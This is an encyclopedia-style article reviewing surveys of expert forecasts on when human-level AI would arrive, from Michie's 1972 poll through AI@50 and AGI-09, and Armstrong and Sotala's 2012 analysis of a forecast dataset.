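# Surveys on When Human-Level AI Would Arrive, 1972 to 2009

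## Michie's 1972 poll of computer scientists

Human-level AI means a machine that matches human intellectual ability in general, not just at one task such as chess. Individual scientists have been guessing when it will arrive since the 1950s, but researchers polled groups about it only a handful of times between 1972 and 2009. The best-known polls are one published in 1973 by Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, one taken at the AI@50 conference in 2006, and one of people attending the AGI-09 conference in 2009. All of them were small and their questions were worded differently, but writers on AI still cite them as evidence of what experts used to expect.

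A timeline forecast is a statement of when human-level AI will arrive, and pollsters have two main ways of asking for one. A single-date question asks for one date or span of years. A probability question asks by what year the respondent gives human-level AI a stated chance of arriving, such as 10%, 50% or 90%. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 10% chance within ten years and an even chance within forty, and also suspects that it may never happen. She can say most of this in reply to a probability question. If she is asked for a single date, she has to pick one answer, and readers can't tell whether she meant the even-odds year, the year by which she felt nearly sure, or a round figure. Researchers usually summarize the answers to either kind of question by their median, the middle answer when all are put in order.

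People often contrast Michie's poll with the confident forecasts of the field's founders. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes three of them. Herbert Simon in 1957 expected machines to handle the whole range of human problems in "a visible future". I. J. Good in 1962 guessed that a machine that would set off an explosion in science would arrive in 1978, and Marvin Minsky in 1967 expected the problem of artificial intelligence to take about a generation to solve. These men volunteered their forecasts, but a poll also includes people who would not have given a date unasked.

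### An earlier question about IQ tests

Muehlhauser describes Michie's poll as the earliest expert survey on the subject that he has. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, comes close to being an earlier one. It tried out what Gordon and Helmer called the Delphi technique. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons for the unusual ones, and may then revise their own. The aim is to reach something like a consensus without a meeting, where a persuasive or famous participant can sway the others.

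Gordon and Helmer sent four questionnaires, about two months apart, to each of six panels on subjects from population to weapons. They approached some 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. They asked the automation panel, among other things, when there would be a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The panel first gave dates for this item in the second round, when the questionnaire still used a looser phrase about machine intelligence, and the answers ranged as far as "never". The third round used the IQ wording and gave a median of 1995, with the middle half of the answers between 1985 and 2025. For the last round, Gordon and Helmer explained that "comprehend" only meant being able to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000.

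It is impossible to say how much of that narrowing came from the clearer wording and how much from the panellists seeing one another's answers, since both happened at once. The samples were also small, with an average of fourteen or fifteen completed questionnaires per panel in each round, and the panels' membership kept changing. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged this. They also conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a specific date for something that would happen gradually. The problem with asking for a specific date applies to human-level AI at least as much as to anything on their list.

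Unlike Michie, however, they asked for probabilities. The 1990 date is the median of the years by which individual panellists gave the machine a 50% chance. They also asked three of the panels, including automation, for 90% years. For events that these panels dated to 2000 or earlier, the 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far off as the 50% year. Applying that ratio to the IQ machine turns a wait of 26 years into about 47, which puts 90% confidence at around 2011. This is only a rule of thumb, and the panel may have answered differently for this item, but it shows roughly how uncertain a date like 1990 can be. No machine met the description in 1990 or in 2000.

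The RAND item counts only loosely as a survey on human-level AI, because a high score on a printed IQ test is one ability among many. Michie (1973) gave a good example of what such a test leaves out in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. The computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back, he wrote, did not need to plan, because programmers had supplied a routine for every probable situation. Going down to the tobacconist and back is much harder, since the stairs may be blocked, the front door may be locked, or it may be raining. A machine could do brilliantly on the IQ test and still be unable to make that trip. It therefore seems fair to treat the RAND item as a forerunner and Michie's as the first known poll about adult human intelligence as a whole.

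### From Lake Como to sixty-seven scientists

Michie published the results in the same article, which appeared in *Nature* in February 1973. The poll, taken the previous year, covered sixty-seven computer scientists from Britain and the United States who worked on machine intelligence or a closely related subject. Michie gave few other details and did not say who had conducted it. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a web page from a project that collects AI forecasts, therefore calls it unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

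Powell (2023) has since cleared this up in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, using the archives of the Rockefeller Foundation and Michie's own papers. In June 1972, with Rockefeller funding, Michie brought ten men together at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. They included John McCarthy and researchers from Stanford, Xerox, IBM and Mitsubishi. The one outsider was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a banker whom Michie wanted as a "lay assessor". Michie gave each participant two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. He later sent the same questionnaire to the sixty-seven. The poll was therefore Michie's, and he had designed it for a meeting about risks and benefits, which explains why a question about dates appears alongside one about machines taking over.

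The two copies suggest that he wanted to see whether four days of discussion would change anyone's mind. The RAND approach is nearly the opposite, since its experts never meet. Powell gives no figures from either day, so it is not known whether anyone changed their mind. Some participants doubted that the exercise made sense, including McCarthy, who thought it "too early to speculate", but Powell reports that the group then speculated quite freely.

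Michie was also worried about funding that year. The mathematician James Lighthill was reviewing AI for the Science Research Council, which paid for much of British research, and Powell finds that Michie knew before the meeting that the review would probably turn money away from work like his, which it did. The August issue of the AI researchers' newsletter SIGART (1973) carried a *Times* report from June in which Michie described his team as living "from hand to mouth" on funds from the Continent. The same issue reprinted an article from *Science* in which Allen Hammond wrote that the field had moved past the "excess optimism" of its early years but that people still judged it by its old promises.

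It is unclear how this affected the answers. A researcher who fears for his grant has reason to promise useful results soon, but also to keep quiet about thinking machines if he has just watched a colleague get into trouble over robots. Most of the respondents may not have thought about it, since the worst of the trouble was in Britain and became public only after the poll. Michie also did not explain how he chose the sixty-seven or how many people he had written to, so the response rate is unknown. If he mostly asked people he knew, as he had for Lake Como, the result could suffer from a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people in a sample are not typical of their field.

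Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting progress, and that for the time being one could only record samples of subjective opinion.

### The answers on timing

Michie asked respondents how many years it would take to develop a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". The wording at Villa Serbelloni had been "intelligence approximating that of adult humans", which is perhaps slightly weaker. Respondents marked a scale from five to fifty years, with an option for longer than fifty. Each gave a single date, and as far as Muehlhauser can tell, nobody asked them how confident they were.

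Michie showed the results only as a graph. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) printed them as a table later that year, and Muehlhauser takes his percentages from that table. The calendar years below are counted from 1972.

| Answer | Share of respondents | Calendar years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | by 1992 | too early |
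| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 | too early |
| More than 50 years | 42% | after 2022 | not refuted |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Some of the 67 people polled probably skipped the question, since 21 out of 67 is 31% and 22 is 33%, so no whole number of people gives 32%. If 60 people answered, a split of 16, 19 and 25 would give exactly the reported percentages. If 63 answered, a split of 17, 20 and 26 would give 27%, 32% and 41%. Either way, the timing results seem to rest on a little over 60 people at most, and one changed answer would have shifted a share by about one and a half points.

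In one place, AI Impacts says that almost all participants predicted human-level systems would take over twenty years, which cannot be right if 27% said twenty years or less. It then says that respondents were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more, which suggests that the error is in the word "over." Presumably, nearly everyone in the most optimistic group chose twenty years and hardly anyone chose five or ten, so almost all participants predicted twenty years or more.

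The median takes a little work, because the answers come in bands. Starting from the shortest waits, the first 27% of respondents are at twenty years or less. The next 32% bring the running total to 59%, so the middle respondent is somewhere in that second group. One can take the mark on the scale at face value, in which case the median answer is 50 years, or 2022. Or one can suppose that people who marked fifty meant anything between twenty and fifty, and that they were spread evenly over the gap. The middle respondent is then 23 points into a band of 32 points, about 72% of the way through:

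20 + (23 ÷ 32) × 30 ≈ 42 years, or about 2014.

Both figures are defensible. They differ by eight years only because a mark on the poll's coarse scale can be read in two ways, and anyone who quotes a single median has chosen one reading, perhaps without noticing. An average would be worse, since nobody knows what numbers to use for the 42%.

No machine had matched an adult's general ability by 1992 or by 2022, so the first two groups, about 59% of the answers, were too early. The median answer was also too early on both readings. The people who said more than 50 years were right, but they risked very little, since their group would have included both a scientist who expected the machine in 2025 and one who thought it impossible. That group was also the largest of the three, which comes up in arguments over whether the experts of the time were as over-optimistic as their reputation suggests.

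### Takeover, culture and industry

About half of those who answered the question about an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called the risk "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Michie gave no exact numbers and did not say how many people left the question blank. People who skip such a question may well differ from those who answer it.

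It is also unclear which danger the respondents had in mind, because the questionnaire used one word for all of them. According to Powell, the Lake Como group had discussed several different dangers, including a gradual loss of freedom as people hand decisions to machines, a loss of control because no one understands the systems any longer, and the use of computers by political megalomaniacs. In *Nature*, Michie focused on city dwellers coming to depend on automatic networks for power, traffic, police and banking that they could no longer fully understand or control. His remedies included auditing procedures for computer programs. A respondent could have thought that sort of dependence quite likely and still have called the risk of a takeover by machines with aims of their own negligible.

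Michie asked respondents whether human intellectual and cultural life would atrophy, be unaffected or be enhanced, and reported that most expected enhancement over atrophy. Computer scientists have no special authority on this question. William Olson, who directed the villa, said the group at the June meeting badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers", and the same applies to the sixty-seven computer scientists polled.

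Michie also asked when machine intelligence would produce "significant industrial spin-off". He plotted the answers as a separate line on his graph, alongside lines for what AI would contribute to brain studies and what brain studies would contribute to AI, but he did not discuss the spin-off answers in his text. That is unfortunate, because Lighthill was pressing the field for this kind of result in his review, and a forecast of spin-off would have been easier to check than a forecast of human-level AI.

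### The Delphi study of AI products

Michie's poll is easy to confuse with a forecasting study by Oscar Firschein, Martin Fischler, L. Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum that included his numbers. Firschein and Fischler worked at Lockheed's research laboratory in Palo Alto, and Coles and Tenenbaum worked at the Stanford Research Institute. They presented the study at the international AI conference at Stanford in August 1973.

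They first divided AI into areas and made up products that progress in each area might lead to. Then they ran a Delphi study in which AI experts gave two dates for each product, one for a prototype and one for commercial sale. The experts also judged whether each product's applications and consequences were possible and whether they were desirable.

Powell writes that this Delphi survey closely resembled Michie's. Both put researchers' expectations about the future into numbers and asked what the results would mean for society, but as forecasting methods they were rather different. Michie asked about one very broad, undefined target, while the Delphi survey asked about specific products, which are either on sale by a given year or not. It also asked for separate prototype and sale dates, whereas Michie's wording leaves unclear whether a system would "exhibit" adult intelligence once one laboratory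 could demonstrate it or only once it was in ordinary use. Delphi panelists also see the group's answers and can revise their own, and nothing suggests that Michie's sixty-seven respondents could do so.

The product study says little about human-level AI and was not meant to. It opens by saying that machines were still far from anything as complex as human thought, and gives the growing influence of computer applications as the reason for the work. An expert could be hopeful about products and still put human-level AI fifty years off, so the "strong mood of optimism" that Powell finds in the paper may not extend to human-level AI. Michie liked the study enough to make it the only preliminary reading for a course he proposed at Edinburgh, in which he planned to cover rates of development in machine intelligence. The next expert survey that Muehlhauser knows of on the question Michie had put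 to the sixty-seven dates from 2005.

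## The polls of 2005 to 2009, from AI@50 to AGI-09

No one appears to have polled researchers on Michie's question again for the next thirty-three years. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), by AI Impacts, lists no surveys between 1972 and 2005, and neither does the group's current list. An informal conference poll may have gone unrecorded, but there is no known polling evidence of what researchers expected during the commercial AI boom of the 1980s or the slump that followed. Four polls were taken in about four years, starting in 2005.

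### Technologists in 2005

William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist at the US National Science Foundation, was interested in "converging technologies", the idea that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science would increasingly merge. In 2005 he reported on a survey in which 26 contributors to reports on that subject estimated when each of many applications would arrive and how much it would benefit humanity. One item was about when the computing power and scientific knowledge would exist to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* gives the median answer as 2085 and the average benefit score as 5.6 out of 10. Bainbridge's own account is an appendix to the *NBIC3 report*.

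Bainbridge asked when people would be able to build a machine equivalent to a human brain, which could be years before anyone did, so the answers should be on the early side. But equivalence to a human brain is a demanding standard, which should push the answers later. A machine might do all the intellectual work of an adult without matching everything a brain does.

The main weakness is that few of the 26 worked in AI. AI Impacts looked through what appears to be one of the reports and found mostly people from government, national laboratories, universities and companies, including a director at the National Science Foundation and someone from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They had less reason than AI researchers to hope for an early date, but also less knowledge on which to base an estimate. They also gave only a single date each, so we can't tell how sure they were.

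### The vote at Dartmouth

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a three-day conference, AI@50, to mark fifty years since the summer workshop there that gave the field its name. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA contributed $200,000, according to The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs*. The organizers polled the audience with multiple-choice questions, which people answered on wireless handsets.

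For years, writers knew the results of the AI@50 poll only from secondhand reports. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) described a seven-question poll in which 41% said it would take computers "more than 50 years" to simulate every aspect of human intelligence and another 41% said "never". The remaining 18% gave shorter times. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* adds that the web page with the results is no longer accessible and lists the number of voters as unknown.

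*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) has since filled in much of this. Vincent Müller, a philosopher who had been at the conference, and Nick Bostrom, then also at Oxford, obtained the results from the organizers. The poll had 39 questions over the three days. The paper includes three from the first day, which are condensed here.

| Question | Votes | Within 50 years | Later | Never |
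|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 23 (19%) | 50 (41%) | 50 (41%) |
| Understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | 89 | 44 (49%) | 26 (29%) | 19 (21%) |
| Understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought | 110 | 51 (46%) | 44 (40%) | 15 (14%) |

Of the 73 people who thought the first of these would ever happen, 50 (68%) put it more than fifty years away. Only nine of the 123 expected it within twenty-five years.

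The full wording makes these answers look even more pessimistic. The organizers asked for the *earliest* that machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", but the second-hand version left out "earliest". Someone who thought 2070 the most likely date but 2040 quite possible should, strictly, have chosen an answer under fifty years. It is unclear how many people read the question that carefully before pressing a button.

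The phrase "every other aspect" matters too. It echoes the proposal for the 1956 workshop, which conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Muehlhauser has suggested that some voters took it to include consciousness, and the answers to the other two questions partly support this. When the organizers asked about human thought and left out "every aspect", the share answering "never" fell from 41% to 21% and 14%. If the 110 people who voted on the brain's architecture were all among the 123, then at most 15 of the 50 who had said "never" said it again and at most 13 skipped the question, so at least 22 now gave a date. They were not necessarily contradicting themselves, since understanding the brain well enough to simulate thought is different from simulating everything the mind does. So it would be a mistake to quote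 the 41% as the share of AI researchers who thought human-level AI impossible.

It is also unclear how many of the voters were AI researchers. Goertzel and colleagues called them a handpicked group of academics, while Müller and Bostrom list prominent researchers, the surviving participants of 1956, a few theoreticians and graduate students sponsored by DARPA. The sponsored graduate students and postdocs numbered several dozen, so they could have cast a third of the votes or more. Muehlhauser suspected that many of the voters were students, but the totals don't separate them from the professors. The 1956 participants also disagreed with one another. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056, whereas Oliver Selfridge expected computers to fall short of it.

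### Klein's 888 friends

In August 2007 Bruce Klein, a futurist, asked a single question online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" He got 888 replies, and about half gave dates before 2050, according to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) put the median between 2030 and 2050.

Klein's 888 respondents were "friends" of an unspecified sort rather than a random sample, so the usual margin of error for a sample that size, about three percentage points, does not apply. He worked at the time for Novamente, an AI company that Ben Goertzel had founded, and for the Singularity Institute, whose founders created it because they expected machines to overtake people. Sandberg and Bostrom say that AI optimists dominated the poll. The question also presupposes that AI will surpass human intelligence, which is a higher bar than the other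 polls set, since surpassing people should come later than matching them. Although this was by far the largest of these polls, its result seems to be very weak evidence about experts.

### Twenty-one people at AGI-09

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the name a minority of researchers adopted for the attempt to build a generally intelligent machine rather than programs for particular tasks. At AGI-09, the field's conference in March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel gave participants a paper questionnaire. They reported the results in *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). They had adapted their method from expert elicitation, in particular a study of how climate scientists judged the effect of airborne particles on warming. Such studies question a small number of specialists at length, and the AGI-09 survey likewise combined standard questions with follow-ups for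 each person, which partly explains why it had only 21 respondents.

Eleven of the respondents were academics: six PhD students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar. Three led research at independent AI organizations and three at information technology organizations. Two were researchers at large corporations, one was a senior administrator at a non-profit, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research. Goertzel and colleagues called the group "leading specialists", which overstates the standing of the students and the attorney.

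Baum and colleagues asked about four milestones, which Goertzel and colleagues describe briefly:

- passing the Turing test, by being taken for a person in conversation
- handling problems at the level of a third-grade pupil, a child of about eight or nine
- doing scientific work of Nobel quality
- going beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence.

For each one, respondents gave a best estimate and the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance. Sandberg and Bostrom list these medians for the first three:

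| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third grade | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

The 50% column actually contains the best estimates. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* finds this reading consistent with everyone's answers except those of one participant, who seems to have meant something else by "best guess". The median best estimate for a machine that could pass the Turing test was 2040, but the range was very wide. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance within eleven years and a 90% chance only within sixty-six.

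*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a median of 2045 for superhuman intelligence, but changing one answer could have made it later. In a blog post also titled *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), the writer Nader Elhefnawy counted the answers on a chart in the magazine article by Goertzel and colleagues. Eleven of the 21 gave a date by the 2040s and nine said "never". The median is the eleventh answer, so it would have moved past the 2040s if one of those eleven people had said "never" instead.

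#### Which comes first?

The respondents disagreed about the order in which AI would reach the milestones, except that none expected superhuman AI to come before the others. One thought Nobel-quality work would be easier than the Turing test, because to pass as human a very capable machine must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another made a similar point about having to fake human irrationality and emotion. A third thought that advances in language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a child. The medians put the third-grade exam first, then the Turing test, then Nobel-quality work, but each median was calculated for a single milestone, so together they don't show these disagreements.

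The respondents may also have had different Turing tests in mind. When some asked which kind was meant, Baum and colleagues encouraged them to think of a one-hour conversation, because chatbots might get through a five-minute one with tricks. One respondent wrote in a 2010 blog post, also titled *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, that he had always assumed judges who understood psychiatry, brain function and AI. Müller and Bostrom read the survey as treating the Turing test as a measure of all intelligent human behavior, but AI Impacts points to a passage in which Baum and colleagues compare it to a social conversation, which one might expect to be much easier than Nobel-level science. If most respondents had a social conversation in mind, the 2040 date was not quite a forecast of human-level AI, although later lists use it as one.

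#### Money and harm

Baum and colleagues also asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion in funding, though a misprint made this $1 billion in some of the text. The respondents' dates moved by only a few years. Because of the misprint, we can't tell which sum they had in mind, but so small a change is striking even for $1 billion. Several feared that scholars would turn to administration and making money, and many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. Goertzel and colleagues seem right to argue that these views are probably sincere, since the respondents would have been the first to benefit from the money. Not all of them were cautious, however. The respondent with the blog thought that a well-designed project could almost certainly reach human-level AGI in ten years for $2 billion to $4 billion.

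Respondents also estimated how likely a strongly negative outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company. Four put the chance above 60% whoever built it. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders, and the others disagreed about which was the most dangerous. Some worried mainly about the AGI itself and others about the people who would control it. An average would mean little because there were only 21 respondents and their answers varied so much.

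### Who answers such a survey

In *when will the computers get radically brilliant?* (2010), a critic on the blog Apocalyptic AI objected to polling an AGI conference because the people who attend are the AI researchers most likely to believe in AGI. AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect such a selection effect. People who think a project will succeed soon are more likely to join it, and people tend to be too optimistic about how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers also work on the problem most directly, so they may know more about it than anyone else.

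How much AI researchers know about when human-level AI will arrive is debatable. In an online discussion of a later poll, *Sandberg, A. and Bostrom, N. (2011): Machine Intelligence Survey*, one commenter compared asking them for a date to asking the Montgolfier brothers, the balloon pioneers, when people would land on the Moon. The brothers were experts on what had been done but not on what was still required.

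At AI@50, 19% of voters expected machines to simulate all of human intelligence within fifty years. At AGI-09, by Elhefnawy's count, 15 of 21 expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s. The questions were too different for this gap to measure the effect of who was polled. Müller and Bostrom made a fairer comparison in 2012 and 2013 by putting one question to several groups. The median year for a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs was 2040 among people from two AGI conferences and 2050 among the hundred most-cited AI authors. This suggests that polling AGI enthusiasts brings the date forward by about a decade, and that much of the gap between AI@50 and AGI-09 is probably due to the wording of the questions.

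Even a decade may be an underestimate, since the figure depends on who replied. Toby Walsh, in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), noted that the AGI group was the keenest to take part. About 65% of them answered, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied. The three who answered gave no sign that non-respondents were more pessimistic, but the other 25 still did not reply.

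Another problem with Baum and colleagues' survey is that Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote it, was also a leader of the field it covered. He had popularized the term AGI and helped to start the conference series. The questionnaires were not anonymous, so a PhD student hoping for a career in AGI could have been giving a forecast, under their own name, to one of the field's best-known advocates. Nobody knows how many people declined to take part. None of this shows that anyone changed an answer to please him, and the replies about funding were not what an advocate would have wanted. Goertzel later polled the AGI-11 conference with the writer James Barrat, and AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* describes the results as fairly similar, but this is weak confirmation because the second poll drew on the same conference series.

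The double role matters more for the conclusions of Goertzel and colleagues. They wrote that their results agreed "in broad terms" with AI@50 and Klein's poll, and that all three showed significant numbers of informed people expecting AGI around mid-century. The critic on Apocalyptic AI replied that 82% of the Dartmouth voters had said "never" or more than fifty years. He was right that the two conferences' results do not agree. The other 23 of the 123 Dartmouth voters may be a significant number, but they were a small minority, while most respondents at AGI-09 expected AGI by around mid-century.

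### The AGI-09 milestones and later events

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They had instructed the model to adopt a humanlike persona. If this counts as passing the test, the milestone arrived five years after the median 10% date and fifteen years before the median best estimate. But Baum and colleagues had steered people away from the five-minute version, and the judges were students and online recruits rather than experts in exposing machines. The experiment therefore does not settle the matter for a respondent who had pictured an hour with a skeptical specialist.

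Most respondents expected progress from combining many approaches. Among the specific approaches on the questionnaire, which included neural networks, probability theory had the most support, but none had strong support from more than a few people. GPT-4.5 is a neural network, so although the respondents' dates may turn out to be fairly good, it would be hard to credit them with foreseeing the technology.

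The median best estimate for Nobel-quality science is 2045. On a strict reading, the mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 do not count, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and the milestone was about scientific work. A looser reading would count a proof of comparable importance. That seems closer to what respondents had in mind, because their comments were about powerful and creative thinking and not about any particular science. But someone who had imagined a machine planning experiments and discovering something new about nature could reasonably say that a proof is a different achievement.

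### The polls from 1972 to 2009

The last column of the table shows the number of years from each poll to its median answer. Michie's poll has two figures because his scale can be read in two ways. In Müller and Bostrom's version of his graph, the figures printed as percentages add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people.

| Year | Respondents | Wording | Result | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
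| 1972 (Michie) | 67 computer scientists in or near AI | "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" | median 2014 or 2022 | 42 or 50 |
| 2005 (Bainbridge) | 26 contributors to technology reports, few of them in AI | ability to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" | median 2085 | 80 |
| 2006 (AI@50) | 123 voters, including researchers and students | earliest that machines will "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence" | 19% within 50 years, 41% later, 41% never | more than 50 |
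| 2007 (Klein) | 888 online "friends" | "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" | median between 2030 and 2050 | 23 to 43 |
| 2009 (AGI-09) | 21 conference participants, mostly AI researchers | passing the Turing test | medians 2020 (10%), 2040 (50%), 2075 (90%) | 11, 31 and 66 |

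## Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 analysis and the error in it

Michie's poll and a few others later became part of a much larger collection, mostly of forecasts that people had chosen to make in print or in public. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used the collection to assess how much trust timeline forecasts deserve. Stuart Armstrong was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their most widely quoted result, that AI experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, came from misreading a column in a spreadsheet.

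### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered the MIRI dataset by searching the literature for predictions about AI from 1950 on. Muehlhauser and the Singularity Institute commissioned and paid for the work, according to Armstrong's *ai timeline prediction data* (2012). Wang and Potter found 257 predictions, using the word loosely to include plans for building an AI, scenarios of what would follow if someone built one, and arguments that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 entries gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

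Sotala sorted the entries into categories. Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using these rules:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If someone named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- For a survey, he took the answer of the median expert.
- If someone dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged, since the list had about as many of one as of the other.

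Some phrases required judgement. "Within thirty years" could be a range, with its midpoint fifteen years away, or an end date thirty years away. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that under these rules "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" might come out fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing. In his 2012 talk *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong called the process "somewhat subjective" and invited people to make their own estimates. He also said he had not filtered the forecasts by what each forecaster meant by AI, because there were too few to divide.

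Next he calculated the number of years between each forecast and the predicted date. He and Sotala plotted these waiting times for different groups and compared the graphs by eye. In the comments on his blog post *AI timeline predictions* (2012), Armstrong explained that he had run no formal statistics because, with so little data and so many possible biases, they would only create a false sense of certainty.

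### Why they expected experts to do badly

Armstrong and Sotala had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts. They used a checklist from the psychologist James Shanteau, who had studied which tasks experts are good at. Experts tend to judge well when a task repeats, when they agree about what they are looking at, when they can break the task into parts and analyze it objectively, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster can learn from a mistake the next day, but someone who said in 1970 that human-level AI would arrive in 2000 had to wait thirty years. The only item on the checklist that clearly favored AI forecasters was that people expect them to make some errors.

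Forecasters can address this, for example by splitting the problem up or making interim forecasts that come due sooner, but Armstrong and Sotala found that surprisingly few had. Many had instead worked out when computers would match the brain on some measure, such as operations per second, and assumed that AI would follow. Armstrong and Sotala objected that this treats AI as a matter of "grind", work that gets done fairly predictably if enough people keep at it, when AI may depend on new insights, whose timing is much harder to predict. As an example of a problem that needs insight, they gave the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem then more than 150 years old, and doubted that anyone could sensibly say when it would be proved.

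This part of the paper does not depend on the dataset. It gives a good reason to distrust precise dates, but not to think that they are generally too early or too late. When someone at the talk asked which way to adjust the dates, Armstrong said both, and gave his own 80% range as something like 5 to 100 years.

### The findings

The 95 forecasts disagreed widely. Gaps of fifty years were common, and at least one forecast in any such pair must be wrong by 25 years or more. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later put the standard deviation at 26 years, excluding dates beyond 2100. But the forecasts were made over six decades, and someone writing in 1960 had much less to go on than someone writing in 2010, so part of the spread reflects differences in the evidence available.

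Of the 95 forecasts, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala saw this as some support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away, close enough for the work to seem relevant but too far off for forecasters to be proved wrong during their careers. In an online discussion of the paper, also titled *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* (2012), one participant suggested that experts might instead be converging on a date, and that the cluster appeared because so many of the forecasts were recent. If most people writing in the 2000s expected AI around 2030, their forecasts would be about twenty or thirty years ahead even if they had no habit of saying "twenty years". Another participant had seen no sign of a consensus and thought that forecasters rarely cited one another. Settling this would take many forecasts from different decades, and the dataset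 has only about a dozen from before 1980.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that people predict AI will arrive just before their own death, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine had named it in 2007 after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts. In only 12 of these (22%) was the predicted date within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after.

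Five years on either side is a slightly odd window for this test, since it includes people who expected to die just before AI arrived. Sotala had posted the individual figures for an earlier version with 37 forecasters, in which he assumed that people live to 80, or to their current age if they are already older. Nine of the 37 put AI in the last ten years of their expected life and five put it in the ten years after. That slightly favours the law, but the other 23 put AI more than ten years before or after their expected death. AI Impacts also found almost no correlation between people's age and how far off they thought AI was, whereas the law implies that older people should expect shorter waits. So Armstrong and Sotala seem to have been right to reject the law.

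Armstrong and Sotala compared expert with non-expert forecasts and concluded that there was no sign of experts adding anything. Of the 62 forecasts labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, against 13 of the other 33 (39%), and the two graphs had nearly the same shape. Even with correct labels, this would have been a weak test, because chance can produce a gap of about twenty percentage points in groups of this size.

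Armstrong and Sotala also found the same pattern among 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed, and inferred that newer forecasts probably suffered from the same biases. But a forecast from 1970 could only have failed by 2012 if it predicted AI in less than 42 years, so long forecasts had little chance of being included. The data also left out skeptics, because, as Armstrong noted in his blog post, people in the early days of computing often said that AI was impossible, which gave him no date to plot. In any case, even if every generation predicts AI in twenty years, one of them may eventually be right.

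### One poll, one forecast

The rule for surveys turned Michie's whole poll into a single forecast, so the poll carried the same weight as Armstrong's own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207. Armstrong's forecast was also among the 95, and he no longer stood by it.

Counting Michie's 1972 poll as a single prediction, its median, hid the shortest and longest forecasts. Twenty-six of his respondents had forecast a wait of more than fifty years, but Armstrong wrote in August 2012 that nobody had done so before the 1990s. A commenter vaguely remembered such a survey and asked why a poll should count as one prediction when the individual answers were available.

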